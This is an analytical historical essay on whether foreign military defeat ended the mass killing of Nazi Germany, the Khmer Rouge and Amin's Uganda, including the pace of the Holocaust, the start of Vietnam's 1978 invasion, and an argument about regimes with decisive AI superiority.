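# Foreign military defeat as the end of genocidal regimes

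## What it means for a foreign army to end a genocide

Several governments that killed civilians on a vast scale in the twentieth century lost power to foreign armies, including those of Nazi Germany, Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, and Uganda under Idi Amin.

Adolf Hitler's Nazis ruled Germany from January 1933 until May 1945, when the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and their allies finished conquering the country. The regime killed six million Jews in the Holocaust, along with other people it classed as subhuman, as *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* recounts in its survey of the worst atrocities since 1800.

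The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, took the Cambodian capital, Phnom Penh, in 1975. Vietnam invaded in December 1978 and captured the city in January 1979. Execution, hunger, overwork and disease probably killed between one and three million people under Khmer Rouge rule, according to the Cambodian case study in Tufts University's *Introducing the case studies*, part of a research project on how mass atrocities end. The historian Ben Kiernan estimates that about 1.7 million died, roughly a fifth of the population.

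Idi Amin, an army general, seized power in Uganda in January 1971. Tanzanian troops and Ugandan rebels drove him out in April 1979. There is no firm count of the dead, but the estimates in Tufts University's *Uganda* range from 100,000 to 500,000.

### Genocide and mass atrocity

The United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948) defines genocide in international law. Article II lists five acts: killing members of a group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions calculated to destroy the group physically, preventing births within it, and forcibly transferring its children to another group. Any one of these is genocide if the perpetrator intends to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such". Because the definition requires this intent but no minimum number of deaths, a massacre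 can be genocide even when a larger one is not.

That list does not include political groups (United Nations, 2023). Scholars often use the word "politicide" for the killing of groups such as communists or a ruler's opponents. *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) traces the usual academic distinction to the political scientist Barbara Harff, who holds that killers define their victims mainly by a communal identity such as ethnicity in genocide, and mainly by opposition to the regime in politicide. Cambodia is a mixed case. The Khmer Rouge set out to eliminate the country's Vietnamese, Chinese, Thai and Muslim Cham minorities, which fits the Convention, but most of the killing was by Khmer of other Khmer, whom the regime condemned for being urban, educated or otherwise unfit for the new society.

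Amin's rule fits the Convention less well, so writers usually call it a mass atrocity. The best evidence for a charge of genocide comes from his first year, when his men purged the army and police of Acholi and Langi, two northern peoples he assumed to be loyal to Milton Obote, the president he had deposed. Some 5,000 to 6,000 died. But ethnicity mattered there chiefly as a sign of political loyalty, and the killing soon stopped following even that pattern. By the time Amin fell, soldiers had killed members of nearly every ethnic group in Uganda, often on their own initiative and sometimes to settle private scores. The Daily Monitor, a Ugandan newspaper, lists farmers, students, clerks, shopkeepers and the country's Anglican archbishop among the dead. In a passage in the Wilson Center's *Looking Back at the 1971 Uganda Coup*, the Kenyan political scientist Ali Mazrui, who had taught in Kampala,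 judged that decentralised violence had probably killed or maimed many more people than deliberate brutality by the regime. If he was right, much of the killing had no single intention behind it, let alone an intention to destroy a particular people.

Intent is hard to establish even in clearer cases. Butcher and colleagues point out that a regime which kills part of a group may want to eliminate it, to subdue the survivors, or to frighten them into leaving, and that the number of dead often says little about which. "Mass atrocity" avoids the difficulty. Tufts University defines it as widespread and systematic violence against civilians, and all three regimes qualify. (Mazrui's picture sits a little awkwardly with "systematic", but Amin had issued a decree in 1971 that let soldiers detain anyone they suspected of sedition, so the disorder had official licence.)

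### How killing stops

Researchers came late to the question of how mass killing ends. Bridget Conley, who has worked on it for years at Tufts, said in the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Atrocities Early Warning Q&A* that researchers had not really asked it. In *How very massive atrocities end* (2021), she and the political scientist Chad Hazlett later proposed a classification with three types, based on the 43 atrocities since 1945 that killed at least 50,000 civilians.

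An atrocity *ends as planned* when the perpetrators achieve their aims, which need not include extermination. Roddy Brett argues in the World Peace Foundation's *How Mass Atrocities End* that the Guatemalan army's campaign against the indigenous Maya between 1981 and 1983 stopped once the army had the kind of state it wanted.

It ends by *defeat* when an armed force drives the perpetrators from power before they get what they want.

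In a *strategic shift*, the perpetrators stay in power and keep their goals and capacity, but stop relying on mass killing to pursue those goals. They may shift because the killing has become too great a burden, because it has failed, or because power has moved within the ruling group. Sudan's campaign against the Nuba people in the early 1990s seems to fit. The war continued after the assault on the Nuba ended. *Genocide and the canon of historical tragedy*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, attributes the end of the assault to Nuba resistance and to a dispute within the ruling elite, which the advocates of a more limited war won.

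In a *foreign defeat*, another state's forces defeat a regime in war and drive it from power or from the territory where it kills. The definition includes territory because Germany's killing contracted as its armies lost ground, well before the regime fell. In a *domestic defeat*, forces from the regime's own country overthrow it, with or without foreign help, as the rebel Rwandan Patriotic Front did in Rwanda in 1994. Uganda has elements of both, since Ugandan rebels marched beside the Tanzanians. But Tufts University codes it as an international defeat, which seems right because the campaign began as Tanzania's effort to recover land that Amin had invaded, and Tanzanian troops fought all the way to Kampala.

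A foreign army can also overthrow a government without rescuing anyone from it. In 1996 and 1997, Rwandan forces and their Congolese allies overthrew President Mobutu of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. These forces did most of the killing in that war, mainly of Hutu refugees, so the Tufts researchers record the atrocity as one that ended as planned.

*Ending from within* is a broader term for any ending that foreign force did not cause, such as a leader's death, a split in the elite, a revolt or a change of policy. It includes domestic defeats and many strategic shifts. Strictly, it also includes killing that stops because the killers have succeeded. Foreign defeat is much rarer, and Conley and Hazlett credit foreign armed intervention as the main cause of only four of their 43 endings.

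### What "ended" refers to

Ending a genocide can mean stopping an episode of killing, removing the regime responsible for it, or stopping mass killing in the country as a whole, and these do not always happen together.

Saddam Hussein's Anfal campaign against the Kurds of Iraq stopped when his army had attained its objectives. He stayed in office and kept the means to do the same again, which he later used against the Marsh Arabs. According to SSRC, Stalin in his lifetime, Mao and Suharto could likewise start another campaign whenever they chose after each one ended. Even when a regime falls, its organisation can survive. The Khmer Rouge lost Phnom Penh in January 1979, yet they held Cambodia's seat at the United Nations until 1993, and their remnants fought on against the government that Vietnam had installed. In Uganda the regime fell, but other perpetrators went on killing other victims.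 *Notes on the Civil and Political Strife in Uganda*, a 1982 article, records that Ugandans and foreign observers had expected the violence to abate after Tanzania's victory, and that the three years since had disappointed them.

These different senses explain an apparent contradiction in the literature. Tufts codes Amin's case as an atrocity that ended through international defeat. The SSRC essay leaves Uganda out of its short list of killings that foreign intervention decisively stopped (the Holocaust, Bangladesh and Cambodia) and says the Tanzanian invasion contributed to new cycles of killing. The two accounts agree on the main events, but Tufts dates the end of the atrocities by Amin's forces, while the SSRC essay considers whether Ugandans were safe afterwards.

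The Tufts researchers date atrocities by the number of civilians killed. An atrocity begins in the first year in which a perpetrator kills 5,000 civilians in a country, and it ends in the last year at that level before two consecutive years below it. If a different perpetrator kills more than 5,000 civilians within those two years, the researchers count a separate atrocity, as they do for the killing under Obote's second government in Uganda. An ending therefore means only that one perpetrator's killing fell below the threshold. The country may not be peaceful, and a regime that went on killing 4,000 people a year for a decade would count as having stopped.

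Its results also depend on death tolls that are sometimes little better than guesses. In 1977 the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, reported a claim by two of Amin's former ministers that at least 80,000 to 90,000 people had died in his first two years. It added that many sources put the total by then at well over 100,000. If the true total for Amin's whole rule was close to the ministers' lower bound, the four or so years after 1972 averaged roughly 2,500 to 5,000 deaths a year, and on a strict reading the atrocity might have ended while he was still in power. Amnesty International's figure of 300,000 by 1978 implies some 40,000 deaths a year over the same period, and on that figure only his overthrow ended the atrocity. Tufts treats 1971 to 1979 as a single atrocity, which is reasonable given reports of a late surge in civilian deaths. But the example supports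 Conley's (2017) general warning in *What counts at the end?* that changing the evidence used to define an ending can alter the whole account of an atrocity.

A list that admits only atrocities with 50,000 dead will also miss any that outsiders stopped before the toll got that high. Butcher and colleagues criticize an older dataset for this problem, because it counts a genocide only after a substantial part of the group has died. They suggest East Timor in 1999 and Libya and Ivory Coast in 2011 as possible omissions.

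### Three tests

The claim that a foreign army ended a genocide is a claim about cause, and the fall of the regime is not enough to establish it. The claim has to pass three tests.

Whether the killing stopped when the regime fell can mostly be settled by comparing dates. If the killing had already died down, the army arrived too late to have ended it. If the same perpetrators kept killing in areas they still held, the defeat was incomplete.

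No one can observe whether the killing would have continued without the foreign army, and hindsight distorts judgments about it. An SSRC essay warns against assuming that a genocide can end only in completion or foreign rescue. Sometimes the killers decide they have killed enough or fall out among themselves, the victims hold out, or an accident intervenes. Evidence can still make one answer more likely than another. Useful evidence includes whether the pace of killing was rising or falling near the end, how many of the intended victims were still alive and within reach, whether anyone in the regime was willing and able to stop it, and what the killing was for. A government that kills to break a rebellion has a reason to stop once the rebellion is broken. The SSRC essay contrasts Stalin, who used terror as a means and could switch it off, with Hitler, for whom violence was also an end in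 itself. Even a campaign of extermination eventually runs out of people it can reach, so what matters is how many more would have died.

Whether a foreign army ended a genocide depends partly on whether the killing stayed stopped. The same perpetrators might regroup and resume, or new ones might take their place. A defeat that stops only the original perpetrators has ended a regime's crimes, which is valuable, but it has not ended mass killing in the country.

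None of the tests concerns the army's motive, so an army that invades for its own security can still end a genocide.

### The argument from decisive AI superiority

Writing on Econlib in 2005, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether the short lives of the main totalitarian regimes were inherent or accidental. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. Caplan reasoned that such regimes are a limited danger if they cause their own collapse, but that a later one might last if the earlier ones were merely unlucky. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, names Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge among the regimes that outside enemies defeated militarily. It suggests that a state with far more advanced artificial intelligence than its rivals might no longer have to fear them.

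Both authors have in mind the survival of totalitarian rule, which is a different thing from the duration of mass killing. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death in 1953 and then lasted until 1991. A narrower argument, about the killing itself, has four premises:

1. Some of the worst killing regimes stopped because foreign armies beat them.
2. They would otherwise have gone on killing.
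3. No outside power could beat a regime that had decisive AI superiority.
4. Other kinds of ending would not make up for the loss of this one.

Therefore the atrocities of a regime with decisive AI superiority could last far longer than those of the past.

The first two premises are historical, and whether they hold depends on the tests above. The third refers to *decisive AI superiority*, a lead in AI so large that no other state or coalition could defeat or coerce the state that holds it. No regime has ever had such a lead, so history can only offer analogies for assessing this premise.

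The fourth premise is about endings from within. An ongoing atrocity's *ending rate* is the chance per year that it stops. Foreign defeat contributes one part of that rate, and deaths of leaders, revolts, splits and changes of policy contribute the rest. If foreign defeat is no longer possible, the rate falls unless another part rises to compensate, and the premise is that none would rise enough. Part of the case for this is that AI might suppress the other endings too. 80,000 Hours suggests that rulers could use it to detect resistance early and to keep a policy in force after their own deaths.

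The conclusion is only about what could happen, not about whether such a regime is likely to arise or would commit mass killing if it did.

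## Whether the Holocaust would have stopped without Germany's defeat

Nazi Germany supports the second premise, that regimes beaten by foreign armies would otherwise have gone on killing, less clearly than one might expect. Its leaders meant to kill every Jew in Europe, and SS guards were still marching prisoners to their deaths in the week Germany surrendered. But more than half of the Jewish victims died in the eleven months after March 1942, when Germany held most of Europe, and the pace of killing then dropped long before any Allied soldier came near a killing centre.

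### The pace of the killing

The Nazis persecuted Jews from 1933 but did not start killing them systematically until Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. About 30,000 Jews had died by then, some 20,000 of them from hunger in the ghettos. The Einsatzgruppen, mobile units of SS men and police, followed the invading army. At first they shot mainly Jewish men in official or professional jobs, but by late summer they were also shooting women and children. Shootings and gas vans killed at least 1.3 million Jews in the occupied Soviet Union, according to *Documenting Numbers of Victims of the Holocaust and Nazi Persecution*.

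In January 1942 Reinhard Heydrich, the chief of the SS security police, called officials from the main ministries to a villa at Wannsee in Berlin to coordinate the murder of Jews across Europe. According to the minutes, which Yad Vashem's *Reich Secret Document* gives in English, Josef Bühler, who represented the General Government (the part of Poland that Germany occupied but did not annex), asked that the killing begin there, saying that transport was easy and few of its Jews were fit for work. That spring the SS launched Operation Reinhard, its campaign against the Jews of the General Government, with three camps built only for killing: Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka. In July Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, announced that almost all Jews in the territory were to be dead by the end of the year.

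The SS destroyed most records of what followed. In 2019 the biomathematician Lewi Stone reconstructed the pace of the killing using the historian Yitzhak Arad's 1987 list of 480 deportation trains from 393 Polish towns and ghettos. Nearly everyone on those trains died within hours of arrival, so Stone could treat the passenger numbers as a daily death count, to which he added deaths from shootings and at Auschwitz. Live Science's *1.32 Million Jews Were Killed in Just Three Months During the Holocaust* gives his estimate for the hundred days from 27 July to 4 November 1942 as 1.47 million dead, or nearly 15,000 a day. The 1.32 million in the headline is his minimum. About 301,000 of the 1.47 million died in shootings and 91,000 at Auschwitz, with the rest at the three Reinhard camps. Arad must often have estimated how many people a train carried, so the timing is probably more reliable than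 the totals.

The historian Christopher Browning told Live Science that other scholars had already described how uneven the killing was. In 1992 he wrote that 75 to 80 percent of the Holocaust's eventual victims were still alive in mid-March 1942, and that eleven months later the same proportion were dead. According to the University of Oregon's *Killing Centers*, most careful estimates of total Jewish deaths fall between 5.29 million and slightly over 6 million. Applying Browning's percentages to that range gives rough averages for each period.

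| Period | Share of Jewish victims | Deaths | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1941 to mid-March 1942 | 20–25% | 1.1–1.5 million | 4,000–5,600 |
| Mid-March 1942 to mid-February 1943 | 50–60% | 2.6–3.6 million | 8,000–10,700 |
| Mid-February 1943 to May 1945 | 20–25% | 1.1–1.5 million | 1,300–1,900 |

The killing slowed after 1942 because hardly any Jews remained in the area for the SS to kill, as Stone explains in The Conversation's *Quantifying the Holocaust*. The war had little to do with the drop. In his paper, which ScienceAlert quotes, Stone supposes that the camps could have kept up the same rate for "many more months" with a continuous supply of victims. The SS's figures fit this. Heydrich's table at Wannsee listed 2,284,000 Jews in the General Government. By 31 December 1942, the SS statistician Richard Korherr recorded only 297,914, more than half of them in the Lvov district,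 according to the table in Jewish Virtual Library's *The SS (Schutzstaffel)*.

The killing centres shut once their work was done. Killing ended at Belzec in December 1942 and at Chelmno, a gas-van site in western Poland, in March 1943. It ended at Sobibor in October 1943, the month its prisoners revolted. *Genetic and phylogeographic evidence for Jewish Holocaust victims* (2021) recounts how the SS then scrupulously removed the traces of all three Reinhard camps. The eastern front was still hundreds of miles away, in the Soviet Union, when Belzec closed. Soviet troops passed mass graves in Ukraine during 1943, but the first killing centre they captured was Majdanek, near Lublin, in July 1944. By then the deportations from Hungary were also over, and perhaps nine in ten of the Jews who would die in the Holocaust were already dead.

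The killing of Poland's Jews ended very largely because the killers had carried out their plan. If Germany's defeat ended the Holocaust, it did so by preventing them from reaching more victims.

### How the approach of defeat changed the killing

The Allies began to limit the killing well before they captured any camp, by holding ground. Some 1.6 million Jews fled east with other civilians into the Soviet interior in 1941, and they were beyond Germany's reach only because the Soviet army stopped the German advance. Heydrich acknowledged at Wannsee that the start of each large deportation would "depend largely on military developments".

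In some places, Germany's retreat led to more killing. The Łódź ghetto still held 87,180 Jews at the beginning of 1943, many of them working for the German war economy. In June 1944, with the Soviet army advancing, the SS reopened Chelmno to kill people from the ghetto, and in August it sent most of the rest to Auschwitz.

Germany's allies were quicker than Germany to consider how the war might end. Romania had willingly taken part in the killing. Its forces and officials were responsible for the deaths of between 280,000 and 380,000 Jews, according to an international commission whose findings appear in Yad Vashem's *Executive Summary*. In the summer of 1942, Ion Antonescu's dictatorship agreed in writing to send the Jews of the country's core provinces to Belzec, but it then backed out, at first only by delaying. Jewish Virtual Library's *Recommendation to Postpone Deportation of Romanian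 Jewry*, drawing on the historian Jean Ancel, says that Jewish leaders persuaded a minister to intervene. He argued that the rainy season and the coming winter made it better to wait until spring, and Antonescu approved.

Romania did not deport its remaining Jews in the spring of 1943. The commission lists several reasons, including appeals from home and abroad and irritation at Germany telling Romania what to do. It gives most weight to the foreign minister, Mihai Antonescu, who realised early that the Axis might lose in the east. Officials calculated that it would be useful to have some Jews still alive when the war ended. Conscience seems to have played little part, since Ion Antonescu said in February 1944 that he regretted not having deported all the Jews. The policy began to change in October 1942, before the German defeat at Stalingrad. At least 290,000 Romanian Jews survived.

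A comparison with Northern Transylvania suggests how much the change mattered. Hungary had taken this region from Romania in 1940, so its Jews were outside Antonescu's power. Germany occupied Hungary in March 1944, and in May and June the authorities deported about 132,000 Jews from the region to Auschwitz. Most Jews on the Romanian side of the new border survived. The two populations differed in other ways, but the main difference in 1944 was surely that German forces controlled Hungary's government and not Romania's.

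The Northern Transylvanian Jews were part of a larger deportation. Between 14 May and 8 July 1944, 147 trains took 437,402 Jews from Hungary to Auschwitz, about 7,800 a day, according to THMC, a Holocaust education site. Miklós Horthy, Hungary's regent, halted the trains in early July, when the largest remaining Jewish community was in Budapest. His motives are harder to establish than Romania's. Foreign leaders had protested and threatened punishment, the Western Allies had been in Normandy for a month, and a Soviet offensive was destroying a German army group in Belarus. Whatever he intended, the protection lasted only until Germany intervened. When he tried to leave the war in October, Germany replaced him with the Hungarian fascists of the Arrow Cross, and the killing of Budapest's Jews went on until Soviet troops took the city.

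The strain of the war also led the regime to keep some Jews alive for labour. Before mid-1944 the SS had left very few Jews in the concentration camps inside Germany. When the arms industry ran short of workers, the SS brought in hundreds of thousands of prisoners, including some 107,000 Hungarian Jews from Auschwitz. The National WWII Museum's *The Nazi Death Marches* quotes the historian Daniel Blatman, who calls this a "tactical retreat" from the vision of a racial empire. Forced labour often meant a slower death, but many prisoners were still alive in 1945 because of it.

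#### Himmler's order

In late 1944 the SS stopped gassing people at Auschwitz. The usual explanation is an order from Himmler, but no copy has been found. The main evidence is an affidavit that Kurt Becher, an SS colonel, made in March 1946. Becher said that between mid-September and mid-October 1944 Himmler gave him copies of the order for the heads of the security office and the camp administration. According to Becher, it began, "I stop with immediate effect any extermination of Jews".

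Becher had good reason after the war to present himself as a man who had carried orders of mercy. His dates are also doubtful. The SS gassed 481 of the 509 Jews who arrived from the Sered camp in Slovakia on 3 November, according to Zachor Foundation's *Germans Stop Gassings at Auschwitz*. Either Becher dated the order too early or the camp ignored it for weeks. The demolition of the gas chambers may have required a separate order, which the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Himmler Orders Demolition of Auschwitz Gas Chambers and Crematoria* dates to 25 November.

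The architectural historian Robert Jan van Pelt, in *The Central Construction Office and Himmler's Dismantling Order*, concedes the lack of a direct document but thinks the circumstantial case is strong. Many witnesses reported that selections for the gas chambers ceased and that the SS took the installations apart, and a change that large would have needed Himmler's approval. (Van Pelt was answering a Holocaust denier, Germar Rudolf, who had made much of the missing paper. The doubt concerns who ordered the end of the gassings, and has no bearing on whether they happened.)

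Historians disagree about why Himmler gave the order, the journalist Erin Blakemore notes. It went against Hitler's command to destroy the remaining Jews. Van Pelt points to the capture of Majdanek, which had become a public relations disaster for Berlin by October, and adds that Himmler had by then "solved" the Jewish question as far as he could. Hiding evidence from an approaching army is an obvious motive. Another is the hope of bargaining with the Western powers, which Himmler tried to do in the war's last months.

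A prisoner in the Sonderkommando, the group whom the SS forced to work in the crematoria, feared that the ventilation equipment would be used for gassing at other camps. In a note of November 1944, which the French archive PHDN reproduces, he wrote that the SS had removed this equipment first and sent it to Mauthausen and Gross-Rosen. If he was right, some of the killers intended only to move the killing elsewhere. On any of these readings, the order was a response to losing the war, so we can infer very little from it about what Himmler would have done had Germany been winning.

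#### The death marches

The killing continued after the gassing at Auschwitz ended. As the fronts closed in, the SS emptied the camps and drove the prisoners towards the interior of Germany, partly to keep their labour and partly to stop the Allies from finding witnesses. Between 17 and 21 January 1945, it marched some 60,000 people out of Auschwitz, and about 15,000 of them died. At Stutthof, near Danzig, about half of the 50,000 prisoners died in the evacuation, including some whom guards forced into the Baltic and shot in the water.

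Guards had strict orders to kill any prisoner who could no longer walk or travel, according to the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Death Marches*. As the command structure fell apart, they increasingly decided for themselves where to go and whom to shoot. One survivor, Halina Kleiner, came to think that her guards kept the march going because without prisoners to escort they would have had to go to the front.

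Yad Vashem estimates that 200,000 to 250,000 prisoners died on the death marches between the summer of 1944 and the end of the war, and that a quarter to a third of them were Jews. Blatman's estimate is 250,000, more than a third of all camp prisoners. He argues that by this stage the advancing armies, rather than the Germans, determined the timing of the murders. Without the Soviet advance, the SS would not have marched those prisoners through the snow, but it would have gone on working and starving them in the camps. The marches continued until the last day of the war and stopped only when the guards had nowhere left to take their prisoners.

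### What an undefeated Germany would have done

Whether the Holocaust would have stopped without Germany's defeat depends on how Germany avoided it. Hal Brands, in *The Eurasian Century, Part III*, argues that the Allied victory was far from certain. He suggests, for example, that a serious peace offer to Britain in 1940 might have given Hitler the quiet in the west that he needed to beat the Soviet Union. That victory would have left Germany ruling from the Atlantic to the Urals, while a stalemate in 1943 would have left it with Poland and the smaller countries around it, and with hostile powers on either side.

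The best reason to expect that the killing would have continued is the scope of its aim. Heydrich's list at Wannsee ran to 11 million Jews and included countries that Germany had never occupied: 330,000 people in England, 55,500 in European Turkey, 18,000 in Switzerland, and smaller communities in Sweden, Spain, Ireland and Portugal. Those seven countries account for 424,500 people. Adding the 1.6 million who had fled into the Soviet interior and the 290,000 survivors in Romania gives about 2.3 million people whom the list broadly covered and Germany failed to reach. Survivors in Budapest would raise the total. The list was careless in places (its figure of 700,000 Jews in unoccupied France was far too high), and it did not set out how Germany would invade countries such as Switzerland. It is therefore good evidence of what Germany intended, but poor evidence of what it could have carried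 out.

Heydrich also gave his reason for leaving no survivors. He expected hard labour to kill most of the Jews whom Germany sent east. Those who lived through it would be the toughest, he said, and if released could become the "germ-cell of a new Jewish revival", so they would need "suitable treatment". By this reasoning, the killing could not stop while any Jews remained alive. In Namibia in 1904, by contrast, German commanders judged their campaign against the Herero complete while some Herero were still alive, and Berlin interned the survivors.

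Peace after a German victory would have removed several restraints that the war had imposed. At the Wannsee Conference, State Secretary Erich Neumann said that Jews in essential war industries could not be deported until replacements were available, and Heydrich replied that his existing directives already spared them. After a victory, Germany would have had millions of demobilised soldiers and conquered labourers to replace them. Romania would also no longer have had a reason to keep Jews alive in case the Allies won.

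The largest group of potential victims was the non-Jewish population of Poland and the western Soviet Union. Generalplan Ost, a set of SS plans for colonising eastern Europe, envisaged removing 31 million people from these areas over two or three decades, mostly by driving them further east, and settling Germans in their place. The number of deaths would have depended on how the SS did this, but wartime deportations give some idea. Romania deported 25,000 Roma to Transnistria, the strip of Ukraine it occupied, and about 11,000 of them died. At that death rate, more than 13 million of the 31 million would have died, and even at a quarter of it, over 3 million would have.

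Plans are weak evidence, and German planners habitually promised more than the state could deliver. A wartime plan to starve Soviet cities killed far fewer people than intended. Still, Germany's treatment of Soviet prisoners of war had already shown what it would do to people it ranked as inferior and had in its power. Some 3.3 million of them died in German custody, about 60 percent of those captured, and most of them starved. The regime largely put the settlement plans aside after the defeats of 1943.

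In their SSRC essay, Alex de Waal and Bridget Conley (then Conley-Zilkic) judged that Nazi violence escalated "without lull" and that only the loss of territory in the last two years of the war constrained it. This seems right about the regime's direction but oversimplifies the chronology. Open mass killing subsided between the conquest of Poland and the summer of 1941, and after 1942 the pace fell to less than half its peak for lack of victims.

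Hitler also gave way to German public opinion once. From 1939 the regime gassed about 70,000 disabled Germans in a programme called Aktion T4. Knowledge of it spread, and in August 1941 Hitler stopped the gassings. Doctors and nurses then went on killing patients in ordinary institutions by starvation, poison and neglect, and about 120,000 more died by the end of the war. This is about as close as Nazi Germany came to ending a mass killing programme from within, and even this partial halt depended on the victims being Germans with German relatives.

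The most serious objection to the premise that defeat ended the Holocaust is that an undefeated Germany could not have kept killing Jews at anything like the 1942 rate, whatever its leaders wanted, once the SS had killed nearly all those within reach. The SS had reached that point in Poland and would have reached it in one country after another. But the objection does not explain the survival of hundreds of thousands of Jews in Romania and Budapest whom the SS wanted to kill, and it does not apply to the Slavs at all.

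It is harder to assess whether Hitler's death would have ended the killing. According to the SSRC essay, Stalin's death definitively halted the killing under his rule. Hitler killed himself at 56, and had he lived as long as Stalin, he would have ruled until about 1963. His named successor for most of the war was Hermann Göring, though Himmler commanded the men who did the killing. Either might have lost the will to continue it, and Himmler's conduct in late 1944 shows he could put his own interests ahead of Hitler's wishes. But the fifteen officials at the Wannsee Conference included men from the interior, justice and foreign ministries as well as the SS. The minutes record arguments about procedure but none about the purpose, and Bühler asked for the General Government to go first. With that much initiative among subordinates, the killing might well have continued after Hitler's death.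 It is hard to be more certain because the regime never went through a succession it could survive.

The last objection is that the war made genocide possible, so peace would have ended it. The encyclopedia article *Holocaust* explains that war freed the regime from constraints, united Germans behind it, and brought far more Jews under its control. Before the war, the regime's policy was to force Jews to emigrate. Heydrich counted 537,000 who had emigrated by October 1941, when Himmler had just banned further emigration. On 12 December 1941, the day after declaring war on the United States, Hitler told party leaders that the world war had come and the annihilation of the Jews must follow. Historians still disagree about whether he had already decided on annihilation by then.

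All this is persuasive about why the killing began when it did, but much less so about how it would have ended. Victory would have left Germany in control of the Jews in all the territory it had conquered, with its railways free of military traffic and no enemy armies advancing on it. After a negotiated peace, emigration might conceivably have resumed if the Western powers had made it a condition and had agreed to take people in, which they had been slow to do in the 1930s. The argument that the killing would have continued is therefore weakest for a war ending in stalemate, at least where Jews are concerned.

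So the second premise holds for Germany, but defeat came too late to save more than a small fraction of Poland's Jews. The prospect of defeat probably saved most of the Jews who survived in Romania, and Soviet troops saved many in Budapest by arriving when they did. If Germany had won in the east, there would probably have been millions more victims, though how many millions depends on settlement plans that Germany barely began to carry out.

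### Whether the Allies could have saved many more by acting earlier

The best-known proposal was to bomb Auschwitz or the railways leading to it. American aircraft could reach the area from Italy by the spring of 1944. Allied reconnaissance aircraft photographed it on 31 May, and American bombers struck the nearby IG Farben chemical plant on 20 August and 13 September, according to WW2 Days' *Auschwitz Gas Chambers Shut Down*. The deportations from Hungary had ended weeks before those raids.

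Requests for bombing reached Washington in the second half of June. If the trains kept to their average pace, about 150,000 of the Hungarian deportees had yet to leave on 20 June, so a perfectly successful raid that day could have helped at most roughly that many people in Hungary. Actual raids would have done less. Bombers often missed by hundreds of yards, the gas chambers stood beside barracks full of prisoners, and crews could repair railway track within days. The SS could also have gone back to shooting, which had killed over a million people before most of the gas chambers existed. Yet even a delay of a week or two would have mattered, because Horthy stopped the trains soon afterwards. A raid might plausibly have saved tens of thousands of people, and the refusal to try deserves the criticism it has received.

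No operation that the Allies were able to mount during the Holocaust could have saved most of the victims. The worst hundred days of the killing began in July 1942, when, as Brands notes, Axis power was close to its greatest extent. By the time British and American troops landed on the European mainland in September 1943, at least three quarters of the Jews whom the Nazis would kill were dead.

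## How Vietnam's invasion ended the Khmer Rouge killings

Vietnamese troops took Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979, after what were probably the worst six months of massacres under the Khmer Rouge. Most of the Cambodians whom the Khmer Rouge might have gone on to kill were still alive, whereas most of Poland's Jews were dead long before an Allied army came near them. Cambodia is therefore a better example than Germany of a foreign army cutting mass killing short, although the conflict with Vietnam was also one of the reasons for the massacres of 1978.

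### The path to war

The Khmer Rouge distrusted Vietnam long before they went to war with it. Even before they took power in 1975, they were purging Cambodians who had trained in Vietnam, according to the CIA intelligence memorandum *Another Cambodian War* (15 December 1978). The border was fairly quiet in the last months of 1976. But in December Pol Pot told the party to prepare for both guerrilla and conventional war, and in January 1977 Cambodia began to withdraw from the committees that handled border disputes.

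Kiernan, in *Pol Pot-regimen*, a Swedish translation of chapters from his history of the regime, dates the serious fighting from March 1977, when Cambodian troops raided Vietnam along nearly 100 kilometres of the border. Attacks that began on 30 April killed 222 civilians. In late September four Cambodian divisions attacked Tay Ninh province, where more than 1,000 civilians had been killed or wounded by the end of November. These figures warrant some caution because they come from a document that Vietnam published in January 1978. But American intelligence supported the account of the autumn attacks, and people who had fled Vietnam described the spring ones. One Cambodian refugee living just inside Vietnam recalled that his neighbours asked the army to strike back and were told it had no orders to.

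Like some other killing regimes, the Khmer Rouge provoked a much stronger neighbour, and they seem to have underrated it. Officials told villagers that the Vietnamese were weak because they had only husks to eat. Many also spoke of retaking Kampuchea Krom, the part of the Mekong Delta that Cambodia had lost to Vietnam in earlier centuries. It is less clear whether the leadership had a real plan to do this. Much of Kiernan's evidence is what people remembered hearing at local meetings, and in a secret paper of June 1977 the foreign ministry asked only for changes to the border in some places.

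Vietnam retaliated with a cross-border offensive in the dry season of 1977–78, then withdrew. In April 1978, Khmer Rouge soldiers occupied Ba Chuc, a Vietnamese commune near the border, for twelve days and killed 3,157 civilians, according to VnExpress' *Vietnam remembers over 3,000 killed in Cambodia's Pol Pot war* (2018). CIA analysts thought Vietnam's leaders gave up hope that spring of coexisting with the regime.

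#### The purge of the Eastern Zone

The Khmer Rouge divided Cambodia into zones. The Eastern Zone lay along the Vietnamese border and had about 1.7 million people. Cambodians widely thought it was the safest part of the country until 1977. For his chapter on the zone in *Genocide and Resistance in Southeast Asia*, Kiernan interviewed 87 people who had lived there. They described executions in 1975 and 1976, and hunger in a few villages, but most had enough to eat and many thought conditions were tolerable.

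The party leadership, known as the Centre, began to intervene in the Eastern Zone in earnest around the middle of 1976. By May 1978 it had decided that the easterners had "Khmer bodies with Vietnamese minds", and it sent in troops from other zones. Some of the zone's officials mutinied. Kiernan recounts in *Rebel Revolutionaries* that the Centre's forces killed most of the local leadership within a week and then turned on the civilians. By December they had killed over 100,000 people, and possibly as many as 250,000, which is between 6 and 15 percent of the zone's population.

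Some of those who escaped the purges crossed into Vietnam and asked for military help, which gave Hanoi the Cambodian allies it had lacked. On 3 December 1978, Hanoi announced a Cambodian "front for national salvation". Heng Samrin and Chea Sim, two leaders of the eastern mutiny, later headed the government that Vietnam installed.

#### The two-week war

The offensive started on 21 December, when two Vietnamese divisions drove west from the Central Highlands towards the Mekong. The main attack followed on Christmas Day with more than 12 divisions and about 100,000 troops, according to HistoryNet, and Phnom Penh fell two weeks later. Time's *The Military Balance* put Vietnam's total forces at 615,000, roughly one for every ten surviving Cambodians. Vietnam also had captured American aircraft and commanders with decades of experience.

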